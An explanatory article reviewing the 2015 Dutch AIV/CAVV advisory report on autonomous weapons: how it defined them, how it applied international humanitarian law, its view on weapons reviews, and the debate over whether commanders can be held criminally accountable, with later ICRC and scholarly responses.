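# The 2015 Dutch AIV/CAVV report on autonomous weapons: humanitarian law, accountability and the case against a moratorium

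## What did the report examine, and what did it mean by an autonomous weapon?

Loosely, an autonomous weapon is one that finds and attacks targets without a person picking out each of them. A few such weapons have existed for decades. In 2013 the prospect of many more came before the United Nations, and governments, lawyers and campaigners began to argue over whether the law could deal with them. Two Dutch advisory bodies gave their answer in a joint 2015 report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*. One was the Advisory Council on International Affairs, or AIV, and the other was the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law, or CAVV.

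Both bodies are independent and advise the Dutch government and parliament, either on request or on their own initiative. The AIV covers foreign policy, including security and human rights. The CAVV, which dates from 1998, deals with how to interpret international law and whether it needs to develop.

### The request

Bert Koenders, the foreign minister, and Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, the defence minister, requested the report in a letter of 7 April 2015. The Dutch armed forces already had systems that could run largely automatically, and the ministers saw computerised functions becoming more common in weapons, as in other products. They also had a diplomatic reason. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called in 2013 for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots, and a group of NGOs had formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. States had begun discussing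 the subject in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The ministers thought agreement was forming there around the phrase "meaningful human control", though opinions differed widely on what it meant.

They put five questions, which come down to these:

1. What are autonomous weapons, and autonomous functions in other weapons, good for militarily, now and later?
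2. How might accountability change, given the ethical issues, and would meaningful human control or some other concept help?
3. The CAVV had advised in 2013 that the same legal framework covers every weapon, autonomous or not, and that existing law was adequate for armed drones. Did the new debate give it reason to add to that view or change it?
4. What did the two bodies make of Heyns's call for a moratorium?
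5. What could the Netherlands usefully contribute to the international debate?

Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant-general and AIV member, led the joint committee that prepared the answers. Its other members were three from the AIV and four from the CAVV. The committee consulted an ethicist, a defence research scientist, a professor of artificial intelligence and the disarmament director of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. In July 2015, while the committee was working, more than a thousand scientists and entrepreneurs urged states in an open letter to ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The AIV adopted the report on 2 October 2015 and the CAVV on 12 October.

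Because the technology was developing quickly and the debate was very active, the committee looked mainly at the next ten years, up to October 2025. It sometimes looked further ahead, but regarded predictions beyond that date as speculation. It also advised the government to check after five years whether the report was still relevant.

### In, on and out of the loop

Many weapons perform some functions by themselves. The report's opening example is a German torpedo of the Second World War that ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on microphones and steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. To classify such weapons, the AIV and the CAVV looked only at what specialists call the critical functions, selecting a target and engaging it. Mid-air refuelling, for example, is not a critical function, even if an aircraft does it autonomously.

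The committee then used a common classification from *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* by Scharre and Horowitz (2015), two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. The classification groups weapons by the human's position relative to the "loop" of selecting and engaging specific targets.

When a human is in the loop, that person has chosen the particular target or group of targets, and the weapon's autonomy helps it get there. The Tomahawk cruise missile is an example, and operators can redirect its latest version to another target in mid-flight. Many other guided weapons are "fire and forget", so nobody can redirect them after launch, but they also count as having a human in the loop because a person picked the target.

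With a human on the loop, the weapon picks the individual targets while a person watches and can step in. The Goalkeeper, which defends frigates against incoming missiles, and the Patriot, a ground-based air defence missile, both work this way. Incoming attacks arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. Operators know what type of target the system will fire at and can shut it down, although they may be too late to prevent the first wrong engagement. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such systems or were developing them.

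With a human out of the loop, nobody can halt the attack once the weapon is active. The operators know the type of target, the area and the length of time, but not which specific targets the weapon will hit. The standard example is the Israeli manufacturer IAI's Harpy, a cross between a drone and a missile. Its crew launches it towards an area that may contain enemy radars. It flies a search pattern and, if it detects a radar that meets its programmed criteria, dives into it. IAI advertises that crews can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

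The Harpy does not need a more sophisticated sensor than an ordinary guided missile. Scharre and Horowitz compared it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. Firing one without a particular radar as its target would waste it. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours. That gives it enough time and range to search for a radar, so its operator does not have to know of a specific one before launch.

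### The definition

The AIV and the CAVV define an autonomous weapon as one that "selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria" without human intervention. Under this definition, humans decide to deploy the weapon knowing that they cannot stop an attack once it is under way.

This definition excludes the Tomahawk, because a person selects its target, and the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, because a person can stop them. It covers only weapons with the human out of the loop, such as the Harpy. Scharre and Horowitz, like the US Department of Defense, use the term more broadly and count supervised systems such as the Patriot as one type of autonomous weapon.

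The definition deliberately covers weapons that already existed in 2015. Besides the Harpy, the committee mentioned two other kinds with most of the same characteristics: the Brimstone anti-armour missile and sensor-fused weapons, which release several small munitions that seek out vehicles. (Scharre and Horowitz classify sensor-fused weapons as guided munitions because they fly too briefly to search for targets.) When members of parliament raised the inclusion of existing weapons, the cabinet replied that studying how people control present weapons makes it easier to see what control over future ones will require. The written exchange is in the *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

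The two bodies expected that, during the decade, autonomous weapons would perform specific tasks alongside troops and existing equipment rather than replace soldiers. They saw real advantages in these weapons, because computers react faster than people and machines can work deep under water or where communications fail. But computers were far worse than people at reasoning about context, which matters in the many modern wars where fighters mix with civilians and do not mark themselves out. The two bodies also expected swarms of small, fairly cheap systems to come into operation as a new development.

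### The narrow loop and the wider loop

The AIV and the CAVV thought that people described as "out of the loop" were still involved in the use of an autonomous weapon. Much of their later reasoning depends on a distinction between a narrow loop and a wider one. The narrow loop consists of selecting a specific target and attacking it. The wider loop is the entire military targeting process, from setting objectives to assessing the result, and it includes the decision to deploy the weapon. The people who launch a Harpy are outside the narrow loop but inside the wider one. The two bodies wanted international discussions to use "loop" in the wider sense, which PAX later criticised as too broad.

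Their model for the wider loop was NATO's targeting process, which has six steps:

1. *End state and commander's objectives.* Commanders settle what the operation is meant to achieve, within the law and their mandate.
2. *Target development and prioritisation.* Planners establish which people and objects are military targets. They also identify what nobody may strike, such as hospitals, embassies and cultural property.
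3. *Capabilities analysis.* Planners match the available weapons to the targets and draw up options for the commander.
4. *Commander's decision and force assignment.* The staff prepare detailed estimates of possible civilian harm, and the commander assigns the chosen weapons and forces.
5. *Mission planning and force execution.* Planners write a detailed plan that allows as far as possible for the unexpected. Then someone activates the weapon, and if it is autonomous, it selects and engages its targets from there by itself.
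6. *Assessment.* People examine the outcome, including any harm to civilians and whether the operation complied with the law.

The committee acknowledged that this picture is simplified, since the real process often returns to earlier steps. But the picture still shows that the narrow loop falls within step five, after human decisions and before a human assessment. In its 2016 answers, the cabinet placed the weapon's deployment at the very end of that step, after people have decided on the mandate, the rules of engagement, the targets, the choice of weapon and the precautions.

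With an autonomous weapon, humans decide to use force earlier than they do with other weapons. A rifleman, or a fighter pilot in aerial combat, decides just before firing. The last human decision with an autonomous weapon is to deploy and activate it, which implicitly includes the decision to attack any particular target. The AIV and the CAVV denied that the weapon itself decides anything. In their view, it responds to signals from its sensors by following rules that people have written.

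The commander therefore has to know more in advance, including how likely the sensors are to misread a signal, whether the programmed criteria leave room for false targets, and whether civilians are present. Some uncertainty about what the weapon will do is tolerable if everything in the area is a military target, but much less so otherwise. Before launching a Harpy, for example, the commander has to consider every radar that might transmit in the search area over the next few hours. The commander should not deploy the weapon if it does not suit the situation.

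### Full autonomy and meaningful human control

The two bodies reserved the term "fully autonomous weapon" for a weapon with no human even in the wider loop. Such a weapon would act on rules it had learned or made for itself, and could attack targets that nobody had programmed. It would carry out the whole targeting process, from formulating the military objective to deciding when and where to deploy itself. They thought this unlikely to appear within the next few decades and doubted that any state would want it, but they took seriously the possibility that growing complexity would gradually erode human control.

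Others use the term more loosely. Scharre and Horowitz note that it often means any machine with the human out of the loop. IAI, the Harpy's manufacturer, applies it to the Harpy in a sales brochure, *HARPY NG* (2025). By the Dutch definition, the Harpy is autonomous but not fully autonomous, because people decide when and where to launch it and what it may attack.

In the AIV and CAVV's view, meaningful human control makes an autonomous weapon acceptable. The phrase goes back to a 2013 paper by Article 36, a British NGO. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) tried to define it in a way that fits how armed forces actually use weapons. They imagined a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light comes on, firing a weapon each time. This person fires the weapon but has no meaningful control over it. A pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft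 too distant to see also relies on machines for information, but uses that information to judge whether the attack is lawful and appropriate.

From cases like these Horowitz and Scharre drew three components, which the Dutch bodies adopted with small changes:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the use of force is lawful.
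- Designers and testers have prepared the weapon properly, and its users have the training to deploy it judiciously. (The Dutch version specifies testing in a realistic operational environment.)

This account of meaningful human control does not require that someone be able to call off an attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an NGO, had proposed such a requirement, but Horowitz and Scharre rejected it because people have used projectiles they cannot recall since they first threw rocks. A Harpy can therefore be under meaningful human control if the people who launch it know enough about the weapon and the place they are sending it to.

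The ministers had also asked about alternatives to the concept of meaningful human control. The committee considered "judgment" and "predictability" and found both too limited. It reasoned that meaningful human control always involves judgment, but that judgment can amount to mere supervision.

The AIV and the CAVV reached three main conclusions. The first was that existing law is adequate to govern autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law, which regulates how armed conflicts are fought, does not prohibit them as a class, but commanders may use them only where they can comply with its rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. The second was that accountability shifts towards the commander who deploys the weapon and the soldier who activates it, but there is no accountability gap as long as humans decide whether to deploy it. The third was that a moratorium was neither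 expedient nor feasible for the time being, though the two bodies could not rule out that advances in artificial intelligence and robotics would require them to reconsider.

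## Can autonomous weapons be used within the laws of war?

Humanitarian law bans some weapons outright and limits how armed forces may use the rest. The AIV and CAVV placed autonomous weapons as a class in the second group, so whether a commander may use one depends almost entirely on the circumstances.

The report's reasoning concerns armed conflict. Elsewhere, human rights law permits lethal force only in narrowly defined situations, and police usually have alternatives such as arrest. The two bodies thought using an autonomous weapon to kill particular people outside hostilities would almost always violate human rights law.

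### Is the weapon itself unlawful?

Humanitarian law bans a weapon on any of three grounds:

- Its users cannot direct it at military targets and away from civilians. Bacteriological weapons are an example, because the infection spreads.
- It causes unnecessary suffering or excessive injury to enemy fighters, as do lasers that permanently blind people.
- Its users cannot control its effects as the law requires. The report's example is a computer virus that attacks an army's communications but also knocks out those of the emergency services.

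None of these grounds depends on who or what picks the target. The term "autonomous weapon" covers a wide range of devices that share only the ability to select and engage targets by themselves. An autonomous drone that sprayed nerve gas would be unlawful because of the gas, not its autonomy. The two bodies therefore wanted states to assess each weapon separately.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* in October 2025 and updated it that December. The paper also does not conclude that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, but it identifies designs that probably are. If machine learning changes how a weapon works after activation, its user may be unable to foresee what it will hit. Users may have the same problem with complex swarms, whose members can together behave in ways that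 nobody programmed. The ICRC compares using a weapon that nobody can predict to firing blind, and considers such a weapon indiscriminate by nature.

The AIV and the CAVV expected swarms to be in operation by 2025 but did not ask whether a commander could predict what a swarm would do. The ICRC's conclusion still fits the two bodies' principle that meaningful human control ends when people can no longer anticipate a weapon's behaviour.

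The Martens Clause dates from the Hague peace conferences. In situations that no treaty covers, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". In its response to the report, PAX (2015) argued that leaving the decision to kill to a machine violates human dignity, even if the machine could obey the law. The clause might give that objection some legal force.

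The AIV and CAVV replied that no rule of customary law prohibits computerised weapons from using lethal force or requires fighters to meet face to face. They noted that people have fought from a distance since the ballista of antiquity. The ballista is a weak comparison because its crew still chose what to shoot at, and PAX objects to the loss of that choice.

The report's chapter on ethics argues more convincingly that nobody agrees on how to apply the Martens clause. The clause played a part in the bans on poison gas, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and on one reading the absence of a ban does not make a weapon permissible. But the public conscience it appeals to varies between cultures, and several speakers at the 2015 CCW meeting said public opinion is hard to measure reliably. So the clause does not clearly prohibit autonomous weapons, but this does not show that they satisfy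 it. The ICRC left the clause outside the scope of its paper.

### What an attacker has to judge

Distinction, the rule that attackers may aim only at military targets, requires them to know a good deal about the people they target. Soldiers are lawful targets unless they are medics or chaplains, or are out of the fight because of wounds, illness or surrender. Members of an armed group are lawful targets if their continuing role is to fight. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the three criteria lawyers use for direct participation, the act must threaten enough harm, cause that harm, and be connected to a party to the conflict. In cases of serious doubt, the attacker must hold fire.

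The AIV and CAVV thought that no autonomous weapon would be able, in the foreseeable future, to tell a civilian who has joined the fighting from one firing into the air at a wedding, or a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or surrendering.

The report does describe one weapon that appears to recognise surrender. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot in the zone between the two Koreas, can recognise an infiltrator with raised arms and then does not fire. But this is a single gesture, in a strip of land closed to civilians. The ICRC points out that the law does not prescribe any one way of surrendering. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, for example, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle may also be hard for a sensor to distinguish from one about to shoulder it.

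Objects are easier to identify, provided they are military by nature. A weapon that responds only to the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. Identification is much harder when an object is military only because of its present use. The ICRC gives the example of utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which have the same shape as trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

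Proportionality can rule out an attack even when the target is clearly military. The attacker must weigh the expected civilian harm against the concrete and direct military advantage, and may not attack if the harm would be excessive. The standard is what a reasonable commander would conclude in good faith from the information available at the time.

A computer might produce a decent estimate of casualties, but the AIV and CAVV thought the main difficulty was judging whether the military advantage justifies them. That judgement is partly subjective and depends on many factors that can change quickly. Both bodies thought it highly unlikely that weapons would be able to make this judgement independently within ten years, "at least not in most situations".

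Precaution is the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must verify the target, choose a weapon, time and method that reduce the harm, and warn civilians where possible. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be legitimate or the harm would be disproportionate. The two bodies expected that machines would be unable to make these assessments in the vast majority of cases until at least 2025, again because the assessments depend so much on context.

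People would therefore have to make all these judgements themselves, before activation. Commanders may deploy the weapon only when it is "almost certain" that it will not violate the law, and they cannot justify deployment if nobody can quantify the effect on civilians beforehand. According to the ICRC, the user must assess every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and must allow for foreseeable changes in the meantime.

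### A radar-hunter at sea and over a town

Suppose a commander sends a weapon like the Harpy over open sea for two hours to look for the radars of enemy warships. Merchant ships have radars too, so the programmed criteria must exclude them, and the commander needs to know what shipping might enter the area. Distinction is then manageable, because a warship remains a military target for the whole two hours. Few if any civilians are nearby, so proportionality hardly arises. Little is likely to happen that would make the commander want to recall the weapon. The two bodies thought that deployment on the high seas, under water, in the air and in sparsely populated areas would generally meet the law's requirements.

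Now suppose the commander sends a similar weapon over a town to look for air defence radars. The radars are still military targets, and the weapon may identify them as accurately as it identified the ships. But it detects radar signals and cannot detect people standing next to the antenna. One radar may be in an empty field and another beside a block of flats. A street that is deserted at launch may be full an hour later.

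The military advantage of a strike also varies. The ICRC accepts that if an attack on radars is part of a larger air operation against the enemy's air defences, a commander may consider the whole operation when judging the advantage of each strike. Destroying the same radar after the operation has ended may bring much less advantage.

The commander would have to be satisfied that attacking any radar that might switch on would be proportionate at every moment of the flight. If attacking even one of them would be disproportionate, the launch is unlawful unless the commander can exclude that radar by tightening the limits on area, time or target criteria. In most towns, the limits would have to be so tight that the commander would in effect be choosing the target.

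### An attack that nobody can stop

In their chapter on the law, the AIV and CAVV set out the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. They never reconciled this duty with the Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon as one whose attack nobody can stop. They came closest when they joined Horowitz and Scharre in rejecting the demand that commanders be able to abort an attack.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that the law requires only what is feasible, and that artillery is lawful even though gunners cannot call back a shell. However, a Harpy can search for hours after launch, so circumstances have far more time to change than they do during a shell's short flight.

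The operator cannot intervene because somebody chose to use a weapon that doesn't allow it. The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot excuse a missed precaution by pointing to the weapon's design. If using another weapon is feasible and would let a person intervene to reduce harm to civilians, the law may require the attacker to use it. On this view, the duty to cancel an attack means that a commander needs a good reason to choose the Dutch type of autonomous weapon over one that people can stop, but it does not make the Dutch type unlawful.

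PAX made a related objection in November 2015. It accepted that people make decisions in the wider loop, but argued that they make them too early to have meaningful control over the weapon when it selects and attacks a target. In April 2016, members of parliament from D66, a liberal party, cited PAX's warning that preset criteria can become outdated in a fast-changing war. Socialist members asked about a weapon that stays in the air for a long time while the situation below it changes.

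In its 30 May 2016 replies to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet held to the wider loop, saying that selection and attack can in principle be autonomous if there is enough human control before and after. It said that human intervention need not remain possible during deployment, but that a commander who judges that circumstances might change in a way that affects the mission does not deploy the weapon. It added that, with the technology of the time, the number of scenarios in which such a weapon could be used lawfully was "very limited" (in translation).

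This answer is consistent and deals with much of the legal problem. If commanders launch these weapons only where nothing relevant is likely to change, they will rarely need to call one off. But the answer concedes a lot to PAX, because it relies on the weapons having few uses, and it still depends on commanders being good at predicting what will happen. The cabinet expressed understanding for the ICRC's doubt about whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control while the weapon was operating.

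The cabinet also told parliament that there must be meaningful human control over every attack, even when one weapon carries out several. A single launch decision meets this requirement only if control over the launch counts as control over each strike that follows. The ICRC's reading of the law gives this some support. The ICRC treats every engagement as a separate attack but considers each to begin when a person activates the weapon, and it says that person must assess all of the possible strikes.

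### Reviewing weapons before they enter service

A commander's judgement depends on the information available about the weapon, some of which should come from a legal review. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In the Netherlands, a committee of military personnel and defence ministry officials advises the defence minister on this. The committee has existed in its present form since June 2014 and may consult outsiders such as research institutes, arms manufacturers and NGOs.

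The AIV and CAVV relied heavily on these reviews. Their sixth recommendation was that the government apply the procedure strictly when it buys autonomous weapons, with meaningful human control as a benchmark and a key role for the Dutch committee. Reviewers would examine whether the design gives people enough control to comply with the law. The fifth recommendation was that the government use the CCW meetings to press for more states to carry out reviews, disclose more about the results and share information.

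PAX thought this trust was misplaced. It said that only a small group of states carried out reviews, and that they did so out of public view. It added that cluster munitions had passed national reviews and later turned out to be indiscriminate or disproportionate.

When Socialist members raised the same point, the cabinet conceded that cluster munitions and the now-banned types of landmine had passed review. It told the Tweede Kamer that these weapons were not yet illegal at the time, and that states later banned them mainly because some countries had used them in ways considered unlawful. A review assesses whether armed forces can use a weapon lawfully, so an ordinary firearm will usually pass even though its owner can still commit a crime with it. The Dutch procedure therefore allows a weapon to be approved on the condition that specific rules govern its use. The cabinet also admitted that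 it lacked complete information on which countries carried out reviews.

Conditional approval suits autonomous weapons well, since reviewers could approve one for use only at sea. Buchan (2026) similarly writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the review process can also help inform commanders how to use complex technology lawfully. But the cabinet's explanation weakens the case for relying on reviews instead of new rules, because reviewers apply existing law. A careful review will not close a gap in that law, such as the one that existed for cluster munitions.

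The report gave little attention to software that learns. Reviewers assess a weapon as it behaves when tested, but a learning system may later behave differently. The ICRC holds that states must carry out a new review whenever learning alters how a weapon selects or engages targets. In practice, states would have to decide how much change requires one. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, looks to cyber weapons for guidance because they also evolve.

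When an enemy learns to deceive a weapon's sensors, the weapon's users must modify it quickly, possibly near the front, but the law requires them to have such modifications reviewed. Lawyers and engineers discussed this conflict between speed and legal review at length at a symposium in May 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

Article 36 refers to new weapons. For systems that change after they enter service, Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) therefore proposes basing reviews on the duty to respect and ensure respect for humanitarian law in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which is not limited to new weapons. The paper also notes that military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. National reviews are therefore the main way for states to show others that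 they comply.

For that purpose, other states have to carry out reviews and disclose some information about them, as the fifth recommendation urged. Progress has been slow. Wolf, Sanders and colleagues (2024) summarised a meeting in Sydney where experts from eight states compared their review methods. In *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they described weapons reviews as still "far from universal".

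### Did the forecast hold?

The ten-year forecast period ended in October 2025, and the forecast was correct for weapons in use, judging by a paper the ICRC first published that month. The ICRC describes weapons that still match sensor readings to a general target profile. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. The ICRC finds that such weapons cannot reliably interpret context or an ambiguous gesture, and that nobody can reduce the necessary assessments to values in a target profile.

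The ICRC's argument is weaker evidence about what AI can do, because it rests on what the law demands and how target profiles work, and the ICRC cites no trials of recent AI models making these judgements. The ICRC also sees armed forces moving away from the cautious practice it describes as they bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets. At present, a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene, which is more cautious than the Dutch definition would require.

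The basic legal reading now has wide support. In 2019 the CCW states reaffirmed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and their group of experts called human judgement essential to using them lawfully. The disagreement is about what the law requires of people. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe two views in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), a study that the Dutch foreign ministry helped to fund. One is that the law regulates only effects, so armed forces may divide the work between people and machines as they like if the results are lawful. The other is that the law also requires people to make certain judgements themselves. They found no general answer in existing law and listed questions that states still had to settle. One was how far in advance people may make these judgements, which is the central question in the dispute over the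 wider loop.

The AIV and CAVV leaned towards the first view. They wrote that it makes no legal difference whether a person or a weapon selects the target, since the same rules apply, and they based the need for human judgement largely on what machines could not yet do. The ICRC holds the second view, that the duties fall on people, who cannot delegate them to a machine. The two views led to much the same result for the weapons of 2015, but they would lead to different results if a machine could apply the rules as well as a good commander.

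The ICRC also thinks existing law is not enough, partly because states disagree about which limits it already contains. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The treaty would allow the rest to be used only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and would limit the duration, area and number of strikes. Wherever feasible, a person would have to be able to intervene. Except for that last requirement, these rules are close to the conditions under which the AIV and the CAVV thought deployment would be lawful, but the two bodies were content to let commanders and national reviewers work out such limits case by case.

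## Who answers for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon?

If commanders are to work out the limits themselves, it matters whether a court can punish a commander who gets them badly wrong. In April 2015, six months before the Dutch report, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued in *Mind the Gap* that in most cases no court could do so. They concluded that states should ban fully autonomous weapons.

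### The case for a gap

A crime normally requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. A weapon can carry out the act, for example by firing on civilians, but it has no state of mind. International courts generally try only human beings, and a machine would not experience a punishment. So a prosecutor has to consider the people involved with the weapon.

Human Rights Watch thought most of the people involved would escape responsibility. The commander or operator would be directly responsible only if they deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime. The programmer might not have foreseen the attack. Since both give the weapon something like orders, each could also blame the other. As a result, no court could convict anyone for an act that would be a war crime if a soldier did it on purpose.

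The organisation accepted that responsibility would attach "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon, but it was concerned about personal responsibility. It argued that punishing an individual deters others and shows victims that someone wronged them, and that compensation does neither well enough.

### The Dutch answer

The AIV and CAVV answered with a short argument:

1. For at least the next decade, a person will decide whether to deploy an autonomous weapon.
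2. It is unlawful to deploy one without sufficient certainty that the attack will respect distinction, proportionality and precaution.
3. So the person who decides is accountable. Accountability moves from the soldier who picks a target to the commander who deploys the weapon, and possibly to the person who activates it.

The AIV and CAVV added that commanders cannot escape responsibility by pointing to the weapon's complexity or to the time between activation and attack, since both are reasons to be more careful beforehand. A true accountability gap could arise only with a fully autonomous weapon as they define it, one with no human even in the wider loop.

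This answers one version of the objection, that there is no human act for a court to judge, because launching the weapon is such an act. But it does not follow that a commander who deploys the weapon unlawfully is guilty of a crime. Breaking the laws of war is not always a crime, and criminal courts also consider what the commander knew and intended. The argument also does not cover cases where a commander had every reason to be certain and launched lawfully, but the weapon still hit civilians.

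Shifting responsibility to the commander may also put it on the wrong person. Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, draws on research into aviation accidents, which found that pilots still got the blame as automated systems took over more of the flying. Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, fears that courts will treat commanders and operators the same way, although programmers and the people who label training data also shape what a weapon does.

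The AIV and CAVV recognised part of this problem. They wanted designers to decide early who is responsible for what. They also cited Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor as UN rapporteur, who had complained that unmanned weapons stored no information for investigators. A data recorder would help a court find out who made which decision, but identifying that person would not be enough to establish guilt.

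### Deliberate misuse

Ordinary criminal law covers a commander who programs a weapon to attack the kind of vehicle in which refugees are fleeing, and the programming is evidence of intent. It also covers hackers who take over a weapon and turn it on civilians, if they can be identified. Human Rights Watch agreed that a commander who deliberately misuses a weapon is liable, but expected such cases to be rare.

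### Reckless deployment

Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a hypothetical weapon that is programmed to attack a tank but instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Suppose the commander had seen test results showing that the weapon sometimes confuses the two, but launched it over a town anyway, knowing it might kill civilians and hoping it would not.

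For such cases, the AIV and CAVV relied on recklessness, which they equated with the civil-law concept of *dolus eventualis*. Under Dutch criminal law, commanders are liable for a war crime if they knowingly accept a substantial risk that their actions will result in one. The two bodies thought a commander might meet this test by using a weapon in a type of situation it was not designed for, or by leaving it to inadequately trained operators. A significant risk of technical failure could also be enough. They expected the threat of prosecution to make commanders cautious with weapons whose reactions are hard to predict.

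The AIV/CAVV report is inconsistent about how much the commander has to know. Its scenario begins with a commander who "knows, or should have known" that war crimes could result. But a commander who should have known of a risk and did not is negligent, and has not knowingly accepted that risk. The difference matters for complex weapons because a commander may sincerely trust a weapon that deserved more suspicion.

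The bigger difficulty is Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC). Unless the statute provides otherwise, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as civilian deaths, they must either mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The commander in the example knew only that the weapon might hit a bus. If they put the chance at one in ten, it is hard to argue that they knew the weapon would hit one.

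The AIV and CAVV found the literature divided and the International Criminal Court's decisions ambiguous, but said that, on the prevailing view, Article 30 of the Rome Statute does not cover *dolus eventualis*. They conceded that this would leave an accountability gap, but argued that the court could in principle accept the concept. They also said there was no gap at national level, because every national legal system has some version of it.

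The summary of the AIV/CAVV report says that there is no accountability gap as long as humans take the decision to deploy. It omits the two bodies' concession that there probably is a gap at the International Criminal Court.

#### Could the court change its reading?

There is little sign that the ICC will treat accepting a risk as enough for liability. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court declined to do so in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, and reaffirmed its strict reading of intent. That trial ended in 2014, so the ruling predates the AIV/CAVV report.

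A new reading of Article 30 might not be enough either, because intent is also part of the definition of the war crime of attacking civilians, which the statute describes as "intentionally directing attacks" against them. Bo reads war crimes of this kind as requiring direct intent, citing a 2008 decision in the Katanga case. The broader view has a precedent in the 2003 Galić judgment, where the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but that tribunal had a different statute.

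Bo expects the law to move towards asking which risks the user could foresee and understand. But in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), she argued that even this would often fail. Accepting *dolus eventualis* would cover a person who knowingly risks killing civilians. But she thought prosecutors could not meet even this lower standard in most situations where people and machines work together, because the technology changes what people are aware of when they act.

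That article concerns semi-autonomous weapons and AI that supports targeting decisions, so it applies only partly to the type of weapon in the Dutch report. But the same problem arises with both. A commander who wrongly believes they understand a weapon may be harder to convict than one who launches it knowing they do not, because only the latter has accepted a risk.

#### Do national courts fill the gap?

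The AIV and CAVV cited no survey for their claim about every national legal system. Most systems probably do punish some conscious risk-taking that kills people, but the claim is too broad when applied to war crimes. The United Kingdom's International Criminal Court Act 2001, which made the Rome Statute's crimes part of domestic law, uses a definition of intent that closely follows Article 30. A British prosecutor who brought the bus case under that act would face much the same obstacle as one at the ICC, though other charges might be possible.

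Even where the law is broad enough, prosecutors have to be willing to use it. Bo notes that there have been few criminal cases over the way armed forces conduct hostilities, and gives a lack of political will as one reason. The ICC is meant to step in when national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute, but it cannot do so effectively if it cannot convict a reckless commander. The Dutch reply therefore works reasonably well for a Dutch commander whom Dutch prosecutors want to try, but offers much less to the victims of a state that protects its officers.

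### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is criminally liable for crimes by people under their command or authority if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished.

The AIV, the CAVV and Human Rights Watch agreed that command responsibility does not work with the weapon as the subordinate. The doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one because it has no guilty mind. A commander also cannot punish a weapon. Human Rights Watch added that a commander might have neither enough warning to foresee the attack nor the means to prevent it.

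Command responsibility still applies between commanders and their human subordinates. If a commander learns that a subordinate officer is using these weapons to attack villages and does nothing, the commander is liable for the officer's crimes. The two Dutch bodies foresaw problems where the operator understands the weapon much better than the commander does. They wanted Article 36 reviews to help by ensuring that commanders can carry out their responsibilities properly.

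Command responsibility is of limited use in the bus case. Its "should have known" test is easier for a prosecutor to meet than Article 30 of the Rome Statute, but the doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the officer who launched the weapon lacked the necessary intent, there is no crime for which the superior can answer.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) shows how easily command responsibility gets stretched. It first explains that the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later recommends it as a key way to hold commanders liable for deploying weapons with foreseeable defects. Deploying such a weapon is better understood as the commander's own recklessness, which is again a question under Article 30.

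Human Rights Watch also asked whether an unlawful attack by one weapon would put commanders on notice about every weapon with the same programming. The question also matters for recklessness. Unlike soldiers, copies of the same software are likely to share a fault, so once a first wrong strike had been properly reported, later commanders would find it much harder to say they had not known of the risk.

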